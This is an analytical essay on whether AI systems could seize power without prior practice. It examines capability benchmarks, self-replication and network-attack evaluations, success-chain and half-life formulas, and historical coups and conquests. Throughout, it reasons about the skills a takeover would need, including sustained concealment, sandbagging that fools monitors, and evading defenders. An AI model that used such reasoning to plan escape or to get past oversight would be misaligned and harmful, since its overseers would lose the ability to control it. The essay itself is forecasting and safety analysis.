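Anthropic warned in October 2026 that small models might be months away from being able to copy themselves onto cheap household devices. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that its experiments were simplified and ran the controlling model elsewhere, and so did not show self-replication. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), five of nine leading models wrote a program that could copy itself and whose copies could do the same, but none of the eighteen small models that the researchers ran on their own computers did. Writing such a program is only one part of getting it to run where nobody wants it, so "self-replicating" has a narrower sense in that paper.

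### Planning and AI research

For long-range planning, TakeOverBench uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. TakeOverBench counts 40 hours as 100%, so the 12% it listed for Claude Opus 4.5 in April 2026 means about 4.8 hours. Until January the site counted 8 hours as 100%, and the same 4.8 hours would have scored 60%.

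The METR commenter chose 40 hours as an initial guess at a warning threshold. He thought a system with a 40-hour horizon would also have to evade detection continuously and overcome current systems' weakness in settings with opponents or many other agents. METR's chart, updated in May 2026, puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours.

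METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks models can complete, which is only part of what Shevlane and colleagues meant by planning. The tasks are mostly software work of a kind that models have seen a great deal of. A rising horizon is therefore good evidence that models can keep a long piece of work on track, but much weaker evidence that they can plan in a setting nobody has met before, which is the kind of planning the no-practice argument is about.

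AI companies use their systems to help build the next ones, so the models get constant practice at AI research. TakeOverBench measures this skill with MLE-bench, a set of past machine-learning competitions, on which the best entry in April 2026 scored 61%. Each competition supplies a fixed question and a way to score the answer, which researchers usually have to find for themselves.

| Skill | Legitimate practice | Latest measured level | What the measure leaves out |
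|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Finding and fixing flaws in software | GPT-6 Astra at the Critical threshold, by OpenAI's own judgement (September 2026) | Alert defenders; the need to get suitable tools and access |
| Persuasion | Explaining, tutoring, sales, fundraising | Ahead of champion debaters and professional canvassers in the text conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues ran | Suspicious listeners, long relationships, high stakes |
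| Long-range planning | Software projects and other work with many steps | 16 hours or more on METR's chart (May 2026) | New kinds of task; opponents |
| Self-replication | Installing software on servers, which exercises parts of it | Over 60% on eleven simplified tasks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests (summer 2025); 81% in Palisade Research's test, copying another model (May 2026) | Staying unnoticed; real security |
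| AI research | Development work at AI companies | 61% on MLE-bench, as listed by TakeOverBench (April 2026) | Choosing the question; research with no ready-made score |
| Acquiring money and computing power | Payments, purchases and server rental for customers | Among the strongest areas in the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests | Earning an income over months; suppliers who refuse |

### The list depends on the route

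The table has no row for inventing a new weapon or a new kind of machine, which some readers will consider the hardest part. Whether it is depends on how they imagine a takeover. TakeOverBench describes four scenarios, each with its own list of required skills. Readers who imagine a takeover by persuasion will find the debating results worrying, while those who imagine new weapons will see very little laboratory experience.

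Sceptics often have the most exotic route in mind, partly because well-known writers have proposed it. In Yudkowsky's usual example, an AI designs advanced nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) more or less unaided. Nobody has built such machines, so the no-practice argument is strongest against a plan like that.

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, sets aside the science-fiction elements that it identifies as a common reason for dismissing the danger. It assumes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible and that an AI cannot improve itself much or manipulate people better than the most skilled human con artist. The AI still has its speed, its memory of all public data and its ability to make complicated plans. The essay concludes that plenty of risk remains, though less than without these limits. It also assumes that someone has given the AI a harmful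 goal and that safety research has failed, so it addresses only whether an attempt could succeed.

Nintil compares this with war, where an army can win without being better in every respect. An AI would also choose its own plan, so showing that the most exotic one would fail rules out only that plan, which a careful AI probably would not have picked.

People who believe in the danger also have a shortcut, which is to say that a clever enough AI will find a way to seize power that people cannot imagine. Nintil rejects that too, on the grounds that people roughly know the laws of physics and some social science, and so can foresee many of the broad steps an AI would have to take. A forecaster who accepts neither shortcut can look for difficulties that appear in nearly every takeover story, and set aside the steps specific to one.

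### What no ordinary task exercises

Sustained concealment is one of the less practised skills. In ordinary work an AI has nothing to hide, and users generally want to see what it did. Researchers have given models some small exercises in concealment, mainly by telling them to do badly on a test without making it obvious. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed that models can do this and sometimes fool automated monitors, though by the end of 2025 it had not found one doing it unprompted. These tests last minutes or hours, and the people running them may have no reason to be suspicious. In a takeover that took months, an AI would have to avoid leaving any evidence that people whose job is to look for it would recognise. The institute makes a similar point about self-replication in the real world, where a system would have to carry out several actions in sequence undetected.

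AI systems have also had little practice against active opposition by states. They face opponents in games, debates and security tests, but those opponents keep to the rules of the exercise. A government that felt threatened could change the rules, for instance by cutting off services, seizing equipment or passing emergency laws, and other governments might join it. The people in the persuasion experiments were not trying to stop the AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuasive system still has to reach its audience through platforms that can shut it out. The METR commenter's remark about weakness in settings with opponents is also relevant, though it is an informal judgement and newer models may have improved.

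Ordinary work also gives AI models no practice at making irreversible commitments. A coding agent that breaks a program can usually go back to the previous version. The UK AI Security Institute normally ran each task in its tests ten times per model, and a model that succeeded in six of ten runs looked impressive, but it would have a 40% chance of failing if it had only one run. Training also rewards a good average, so it gives a model little reason to learn when a single failure would matter more than all its successes. Transferring someone's money is perhaps the closest everyday equivalent, since a mistaken payment can be hard to recover, but the loss falls on one customer and the agent goes on working.

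The remaining gap concerns the people who run power plants and factories. AI systems depend on them completely for electricity, chips and repairs, but those people have so far had no reason to stop providing these. No task has given an AI practice at keeping their cooperation after they had a reason to refuse, or at managing without them. One of the larger disagreements in the debate is over how much this matters. Some people think an AI that disrupted the economy would soon lose its power supply and spare parts, and so would need human workers for years. Others think a small, efficient system could keep itself going and rebuild slowly. The answer depends on how much hardware the AI needs and how good robots have become by then.

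Avoiding one of these difficulties tends to make another worse. If an AI kept people working normally, it would not need to replace them or face governments, but it would have to stay hidden for longer. The persuasion experiments offer only modest evidence that this approach would work, since a single conversation lost about 85% of its effect within a year. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would make the effect last, and AI systems already have repeated conversations with a great many people.

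## Whether practised skills combine on a first attempt

AIs have had some practice at most of the skills a takeover would use, but an attempt would require combining them in a workable order over a long time. It would be a composite task, one that succeeds only if an agent carries out many different steps and fits them together. An agent can be good at every step of such a task and still usually fail to complete it.

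### The chain formula

If an agent has to get each of *n* steps right, its chance of finishing is the product of its chances at the steps:

P(whole task) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Each *p* is the chance of getting that step right if every earlier step went well. With 20 steps at 95% each, the product is about 36%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a guide to AI tests, uses this example to warn about agents that seem reliable. At 99% each, the product is about 82% for 20 steps and about 37% for 100.

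The formula is exact, but people usually fill it in with success rates from separate tests of each skill, which may be the wrong numbers. A test starts clean, while the fifteenth step of a plan starts from whatever the first fourteen left behind, including small errors the agent has missed. That makes the separate scores too optimistic. But an agent that has completed fourteen steps is probably well suited to the task, so its chance of completing the fifteenth may be higher than its average score suggests.

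The formula also leaves out error correction. If an agent notices and fixes a share *r* of its errors, its effective chance of success at a step rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. Fixing four errors in five raises a 95% chance at each step to 99%, and the chance of completing the 20-step task from 36% to 82%. Fallbacks help in a similar way. If an agent has two independent ways of doing a step, each with an 80% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 96%. An agent that chooses its own plan can favour short plans and steps with fallbacks.

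An AI can fix an error only if it notices it, though, and a fallback is useful only if the first failure doesn't rule it out. In a takeover, some of the worst errors would be those that made someone suspicious, and a suspicious person has good reason to hide it.

### A half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a version of the chain that needs no list of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, with minutes counted as the time a skilled human would need for the work. Its chance of success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

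*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Each added half-life halves the chance of success, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

An agent with a half-life of 16 hours would finish a 64-hour task about 6% of the time. A plan needing 1,000 hours, roughly half a year of one person's full-time work, is 62.5 half-lives long, and the agent's chance of completing it is about 1 in 6.5 quintillion. If the agent fixes a share *r* of the errors that would otherwise cause failure, its half-life rises from *h* to *h*/(1 − *r*), so it would have to fix 98.4% of them to have an even chance of completing the 1,000-hour plan.

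Ord took the good fit of his formula to the data as indirect evidence that the agents of early 2025 weren't good at recovering from mistakes. He noticed that people's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then imply about 6% at 12 hours, but they still completed more than 20%. People may be better at correcting themselves, or the figures may mix people of different ability, since more able people keep succeeding at lengths where others fail.

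The calculation applies only if the 1,000 hours are one connected piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because people could share them out and do them in parallel. A takeover plan might contain a lot of separable work, where one failure spoils only one piece, and that work would not count towards the length.

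### Checking the half-life against METR's horizons

METR has each model attempt every task about six times and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time the task takes people. TakeOverBench uses the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. Ord's formula implies that the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.322, times the 50% horizon.

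The measured 80% horizons are shorter than that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which he considered close enough given the noise. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), put models' 80% horizons at a quarter to a sixth of their 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, Metavert lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, about a tenth as long.

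Noise in the human times explains part of the gap. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for it might raise 80% horizons by around 20% and lower the 50% horizons of the strongest models by around 30%, with wide uncertainty about both. For Opus 4.6, those corrections would make the 80% horizon about a sixth of the 50% horizon. Only the most extreme corrections that METR could not rule out would raise that ratio to Ord's third.

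Ord stopped assuming a constant failure rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted another researcher's analysis, which fitted a more flexible curve called a Weibull. Its extra parameter, *k*, equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is below 1 if the rate falls as the task goes on. The fitted value was around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Agents therefore do worse on short tasks than the half-life formula predicts, and better on long ones. METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, which fits slightly better than the Weibull.

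The choice of curve hardly matters near the middle of the data, but it matters enormously for a 1,000-hour plan:

| Curve | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Chance at 1,000 hours with a 50% horizon of 16 hours | The same with a 50% horizon of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 32% | 1 in 6.5 quintillion | 1 in 34 million |
| Weibull with *k* = 0.6 | 15% | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 120 |
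| Log-logistic with a slope of 1 | 25% | 1 in 64 | 1 in 26 |

All these chances come from extending a curve far beyond any task METR has set, so none is an estimate of anything real. They do show that the "almost impossible" result depends on the constant rate, the curve with the least support. A forecaster can reasonably cite task length to argue that a very long plan is unlikely to work, but not that it has no chance.

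The falling failure rate might be a product of averaging across tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 200 hours on half of all tasks and 2 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each task. It will succeed on 47% of 20-hour tasks and 44% of 40-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, its success would instead fall from 47% to 22%. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could arise this way, so we can't tell from the curve alone whether an agent gets steadier as it works.

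Repeated runs of the same task give more information, because they tend to agree if some tasks suit the agent and others don't. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 83% of METR's sets of runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

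Using these repeated runs, Zhao found no sign that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, failure seemed to become more likely, though the newer data do not show this when restricted to tasks that METR had timed people doing. Zhao's results also rest on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and settling the question would require testing the same task at several lengths.

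The agreement between runs affects how to read a stated chance of success. A 30% chance that a takeover attempt would work might mean that the AI would succeed in three out of ten attempts. It might also mean a 30% chance that the AI can do the task, in which case it would nearly always succeed, and a 70% chance that it can't do it at all. The METR data look more like a mixture of the two, and nobody knows where between them a takeover would fall.

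### How far to trust the longest horizons

METR's suite had few long tasks, which is why METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, 31 of the 228 tasks took people 8 hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those and estimated the rest.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

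METR's newer measurements, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, a 40-hour horizon would reach 1,000 hours in about 17 months. The length of a takeover would then quickly become less reassuring, if the trend holds and if the horizons measure what they appear to measure.

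METR's results may not hold outside its test suite. The tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can check the answers. Each task is meant to be new to the model, but the kind of work is familiar, and nobody is trying to make the model fail.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how its agents performed on the company's own research work, which is messier. Between March and October, their estimated success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are much lower than METR's chart would suggest. They also fall more gently with length than a constant failure rate implies, since doubling a task's length would then square the success rate, reducing 46% to 21% rather than 35%. The kind of work made a larger difference than the length, with 79% success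 at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites figures like these as proof that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) similarly found that none of the six models tried on the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

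Some of METR's new tasks require judgement and have no automatic check. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a test involves deciding what is worth finding out and whether a result would show it. An agent planning something unprecedented would need that ability to choose its steps and to tell whether they were working.

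### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute runs an exercise called "The Last Ones", in which an AI model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The exercise is perhaps the most direct public evidence about combining practised skills, because it measures how far through the attack a model gets.

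In the UK AI Security Institute's April 2026 report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of the exercise. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the exercise, in 3 of 10 runs. In May, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete another exercise, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs.

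With only ten runs, the difference between three successes and six could be luck. But under the chain formula, a small improvement at each step would be enough to produce it. If all 32 steps were equally hard, finishing 30% of runs would mean 96.3% success per step, and finishing 60% would mean 98.4%. A forecaster would be unlikely to notice a gain of about two percentage points in a test of separate skills.

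UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on isolated hacking challenges at several levels of difficulty. A gap appeared in the long exercise, so scores on single skills are a poor guide to which system will be the first to combine them.

The steps were probably not equally hard. An agent that completed 16 steps on average, with the same chance of success at each, would finish about a fifth of its runs, but Opus 4.6 finished none. This is weak evidence that some steps stopped it almost every time. An agent that cannot do one step in a chain cannot finish the chain, however good it is at the rest, so the chain goes from impossible to possible as soon as a new model can do that step.

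The exercise is only partly zero-shot. The institute built the network, so the models had presumably not practised on it, but attacks of this general kind are well documented and the institute set the goal. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, and the institute is building harder exercises with active defences. Failure also had no consequences for the model, because the researchers just started another run.

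Defenders would lower an attacker's chance at many steps at once, since an alarm at one step makes the later ones harder. But to stop an attack, defenders also have to notice that something is wrong, recognise what it is, agree on a response and carry it out in time. If they have an 80% chance at each stage, they succeed about 41% of the time. A forecaster who multiplies the chances of each step for the AI should do the same for the defenders.

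### Games without instructions

The network exercise tests a combination of well-known skills, whereas ARC-AGI-3, a set of small visual puzzle games, tests how a system handles something unfamiliar. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones into harder puzzles.

People can solve every game in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that every leading AI system scored below 1%, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest at 0.50%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. This is the fair comparison with March because it used the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a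 different harness, with features OpenAI had designed to help the model manage what it remembers. Some apparent limits on a model's ability to handle novelty are therefore limits of the software around it.

The scores reflect both what a system can do and how few actions it needs, so a score of 62.7% does not mean that the agent solved 62.7% of the games. The scoring rule, which *Schema* (2026) reproduces, divides the number of actions a person took on each level when playing for the first time by the number the agent took, then squares the result. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more. An agent could score about 63% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the person, and 0.5% by finishing every level with 14 times as many. Efficiency matters a great deal if every action in a real attempt might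 attract attention.

Some of the early difficulty may have come from seeing the games rather than working them out. Researchers made rough text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games for *DiG-bench* (2026), a test of discovery in text games. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five at a time when the leading models were failing the originals. The text versions were inexact because some of the puzzles depend on shapes and positions.

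Of all these tests, ARC-AGI-3 comes nearest to zero-shot. The foundation reserves 55 games for official scoring and another 55 for competitions, but it has published 25, so developers can practise on the format. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months is strong evidence that AI systems can cope with situations they were never trained on. But the games' rules stay fixed, wrong moves only reduce efficiency, and no opponent changes the game to stop the player. An agent can therefore explore more freely than it could during a takeover, and solving these puzzles does not show that it could explore cautiously in the real world.

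### Can models combine skills they learned separately?

Doubts about whether language models can combine skills go back to *Faith and Fate* (2023), in which Nouha Dziri and colleagues gave models problems made up of many simple steps. GPT-4 could add and multiply single digits, but it multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen before and had not learned a general procedure.

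Reinforcement learning has somewhat improved models' ability to combine practised skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports an experiment on Countdown puzzles, in which a player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. The researchers trained a small model only on puzzles with three or four numbers, and it then solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles and about 40% of six-number ones. When they removed one family of arithmetic patterns from the training set, the model still learned to produce those patterns by reusing parts of others.

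The model did combine skills without practising the combined task, but the success rates allow 32 tries per puzzle. A one-shot task depends on the single-try rate, which for the five-number puzzles could be anywhere from about 4%, if all of them were equally hard for the model, to 70%, if it always solved some and never solved others. The model also faced no opponent in these puzzles and could check an answer with quick arithmetic.

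*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) uses operations on data structures to separate three ways that combining skills can fail. A task may be longer than any in training, it may require the model to switch between skills, or one step may depend on the result of a much earlier one. A takeover would involve all three. For example, what an AI told one colleague in the first week would limit what it could plausibly tell another in the tenth.

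*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that a model also has to recognise that a task is composite and work out which of its skills each step needs. This is fairly easy in the network exercise and the Countdown puzzles, because the goal is explicit and the kinds of step are familiar. In the paper's theoretical analysis, a learner could do better than treating each composite task as entirely new if it learned the basic skills from simple examples, then learned to combine them from a few examples of the composite task. An AI planning a takeover could have all the simple examples it wanted, but it would have no examples of an AI seizing power, so it would have to rely on what people have written about humans seizing power.

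## What can be learned from history and fiction

No AI has seized power, but people have done so many times, and others have written about how it went. Language models learn from far more of this writing than any historian could read. If learning about other people's attempts can substitute for making one's own, an AI planning a takeover would start with a lot of second-hand experience, and the lack of an AI precedent would matter less.

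### What records supply and what they leave out

A reader of historical records can learn roughly how often a kind of undertaking succeeds, which mistakes most often ruin it and how opponents usually react. Someone who has taken part in one coup knows that coup well but may know little about any other. Wide reading may therefore be better than a single attempt for judging whether a type of plan is likely to work.

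Records are worse at detail, because participants seldom write down what seemed obvious to them, and some have reasons to lie. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, examines why some coups succeed and others fail. It draws on hundreds of hours of interviews, mostly to reconstruct seven coup attempts in Ghana, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Much of what the officers told him was presumably not in any archive. A language model can learn from his book, but nobody has done comparable interviews for most events.

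Failures are also more likely than successes to go unrecorded. Suppose that every success gets into the record, but only a share *q* of the failures does. If the true success rate is *s*, a reader will see a rate of

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*)

If a quarter of attempts succeed and a third of the failures get into the record, the reader sees a success rate of 50%. Reading more of the same record would not correct the error.

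Records also go out of date, as French commanders who had learned from the First World War discovered in 1940. Readers have to judge which lessons still apply, and they often can't tell from the record alone.

### Conquerors with earlier campaigns behind them

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about risks from advanced AI, drew on European conquests to argue that a small AI could take over the world without overwhelming advantages. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, described three commanders who beat far larger powers within a few years:

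- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he took the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies.
- Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He captured the emperor, and the Spanish then ruled through puppets while they put down rebellions.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand men, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

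Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains part of the Europeans' success. But he doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment and trained them to use it. He suggests the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had because, unlike their opponents, they had experience "with this sort of thing". The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had been taking ports around Africa for over a century, and Pizarro presumably learned from Cortés.

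If this explanation is right, the conquests are awkward evidence for an argument about AI, because the side with practice won. Kokotajlo acknowledges in a parenthesis that an AI would presumably have no experience of taking over the world, but says that an intelligence advantage might "give it the same benefits". Whether it would is in dispute, and the conquests can't settle it, because he doesn't claim that the conquerors were cleverer than the people they defeated.

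He adds that if he is wrong that the conquerors had an advantage in cunning or experience, his conclusion is even stronger, because a small force would then have won without one. That follows only if an AI would also have whatever else explains the victories. Matthew Barnett and other readers of the post argued that the main cause in the Americas was disease, which had killed many people and thrown governments into confusion. An AI might have no equivalent. Kokotajlo at first responded by limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the limit after reading three history books. Afonso's success is his best reply, because plague and civil war played no part in it. But Afonso was trying to hold ports, a much smaller goal than ruling an empire.

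Other readers argued that the technological gap was larger. One cited a military historian who put Native American military technology thousands of years behind that of the Old World. Another pointed out that European infantry had taken centuries to learn how to stop a cavalry charge, while the Incas had only a few years. Macmillan's textbook account, *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, lists the factors historians stress, including the conquerors' boldness, their firepower and horses, and divisions within the empires. There are too many causes and too few cases to tell how much experience contributed.

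Three successes may also be a biased sample. Kokotajlo answers that three conquerors from the same small region, in the same period, can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not fail many times for each success. But some did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had helped to conquer Cuba and led the troops sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. He had plenty of experience, but Florida had no large empire to take over. Pizarro had turned back from his first voyage down the Pacific coast in the 1520s, so his victory came after a failure he survived.

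The conquests do support the idea that second-hand knowledge can be valuable. In the discussion of his post, Kokotajlo suggested that the Aztecs would probably have crushed Cortés if they had been able to watch the Spanish in Europe and the Caribbean for twenty years beforehand. They would have known what the Spanish did without having practised fighting them. By the same reasoning, people who have spent decades discussing what a hostile AI might do are better placed than the Aztecs were, though they haven't been able to watch one, as the Aztecs in his example would have watched the Spanish.

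### Half of coups succeed

Coups offer a larger sample. Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) counts 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. An event counts as an attempt only if people in the armed forces or elsewhere in the state openly and illegally tried to remove the head of government. An attempt succeeded if the plotters held power for at least seven days.

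The success rate of coups has stayed close to a half as the data have grown. *Coups and regimes* gives 245 successes in 491 attempts, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* dates those successes to between 1950 and 2024. The count is still provisional, because in August 2026 Powell and Thyne's data page carried a notice that substantial revisions were coming.

About half of coup attempts have succeeded, even though few coup leaders can have had much practice at leading coups, since those who fail often lose their command, their freedom or their life. This is evidence against the idea that people fail at whatever they have never done before. However, most coup leaders had spent careers giving orders to soldiers, which is part of leading a coup, and in countries with many coups they could watch their predecessors.

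Success rates also vary widely around the 50% world average. Haiti had 9 successes in 13 attempts, while Venezuela had none in 13. With an even chance on each attempt, the probability of 13 straight failures in Venezuela would have been about 1 in 8,000. A plotter there who relied on the world average would have been badly misled. The average also changes over time. Between 2003 and 2010, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded.

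The success rate also depends on what researchers count. Powell and Thyne left out plots and rumours, partly because the press often misses them and partly because governments invent them to justify repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them. It would be lower still if the register included undiscovered plots that the plotters abandoned.

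Coups are conspicuous events, but an accurate record of them is still hard to build. Powell and Thyne began with fourteen earlier datasets, and when they checked the doubtful entries they found no evidence that 171 of the supposed coups had happened. Another 167 involved no open attempt to seize power. A language model whose training text includes all fourteen datasets would not necessarily be able to identify the entries to discard.

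None of these rates applies directly to an AI takeover. Coup plotters choose when to act, so the attempts that happen are those that looked promising to insiders. They want control of an existing state, whose officials will mostly keep working for whoever wins. A government that lasts eight days counts as a success, but a takeover in the sense used here would have to be permanent. The seven-day rule still excludes some attempts that looked successful at first, such as the 1991 Soviet coup, in which the plotters removed President Gorbachev for only three days.

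### Coups as coordination problems

Singh's explanation of why coups succeed may apply to an AI takeover better than the success rate does. Singh thinks a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others do and so has to guess what they will do. In this account, officers outside the plot mostly want to end up on the winning side, so they back whichever side they expect their colleagues to back.

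*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) contrasts Singh's account of coups with two older views. One treats a coup as a battle that the stronger side wins, and the other as a kind of election that the more popular side wins. On Singh's account, a side can be stronger and more popular and still lose if enough people expect it to. Singh's example is the Soviet coup of 1991. The plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that the plotters had no support. The plotters then doubted that their own troops would obey them and called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment.

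Singh also found that coups are more likely to succeed the higher their leaders rank, because senior officers have the connections to shape what others believe. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023) found in *Coup leaders*, a dataset of 474 coups, that high-ranking officers are also the largest group of coup leaders. An AI has no rank and no colleagues who have known it for thirty years, so any standing it had would come from roles people had given it.

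The officers' calculation would also change if they knew that one side was an AI. In an ordinary coup, an officer who picks the winner can expect to keep his post under the new government. He would have much less reason to expect that from an AI, and he would know that his colleagues had the same doubt. Kokotajlo imagines a less obvious conflict, in which one group of people follows the advice of AI systems and defeats another group, and the AI advisers end up in charge. The officers would then be choosing between human leaders, so Singh's account would apply with little change.

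The coordination account explains why an AI could learn only a limited amount from reading. It could learn from Singh's book that expectations matter, but not what particular officials would expect of one another on a particular day. Some of those expectations might not exist until the crisis began.

Orbach also doubts that all of Singh's lessons apply generally. Singh's sample starts in 1950, so it leaves out earlier coups in Europe, China and Japan, and seven of the eight cases that Singh studied closely come from Ghana. Singh concluded that ideology and civilians hardly matter. But in Japan in 1936, some undecided officers were starting to lean towards the rebels when Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to suppress the revolt. Officers who regarded the emperor as divine could not disobey. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would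 not follow the conspirators while Hitler was alive, and the coup collapsed once people learned that he had survived.

Turkey's failed coup of 2016 shows how lessons from past coups can become outdated. The rebels occupied a major television station and broadcast to the nation, as Singh's evidence from 1950 to 2000 would have suggested. But President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. The older evidence came from countries where the government had few other ways to be heard. A language model might well have read enough about smartphones to spot the difference, but the officers lived in a country full of smartphones and still made the mistake.

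### Language models that play Diplomacy

To test directly whether models can turn what they have read into competent action, researchers can give them a strategy game without training them on it. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players lead the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate, then submit their orders simultaneously. Players need allies to get far, but nothing forces them to keep their promises.

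*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduces software that describes the Diplomacy board in words and lists the legal moves, so that ordinary language models can play. Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Its score combined how long it survived, how much territory it held and, if it won, how early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 41.2, and Gemma 3 12B scored lowest, at 29.4. Models that people rated more highly as chatbots tended to do better, so general ability carried over to some extent.

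But the models also played clumsily. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders as invalid, even though the prompt listed the legal ones. Small models often ordered their units to stay where they were, which usually wastes a turn. Duffy and colleagues suspect that the training text contained too little about Diplomacy strategy. Books and websites explain the game at length, though, so the models may instead have seen the advice in training and failed to apply it.

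When researchers rewrote the prompt to explain why attacking usually beats waiting, Devstral-Small's wins as France rose from 3 in 10 games to 9 in 10. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. The model had no extra training, but the advice came from the researchers' own practice, since they had refined their prompts by replaying key moments of the game many times. The models in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also benefited from other people's practice.

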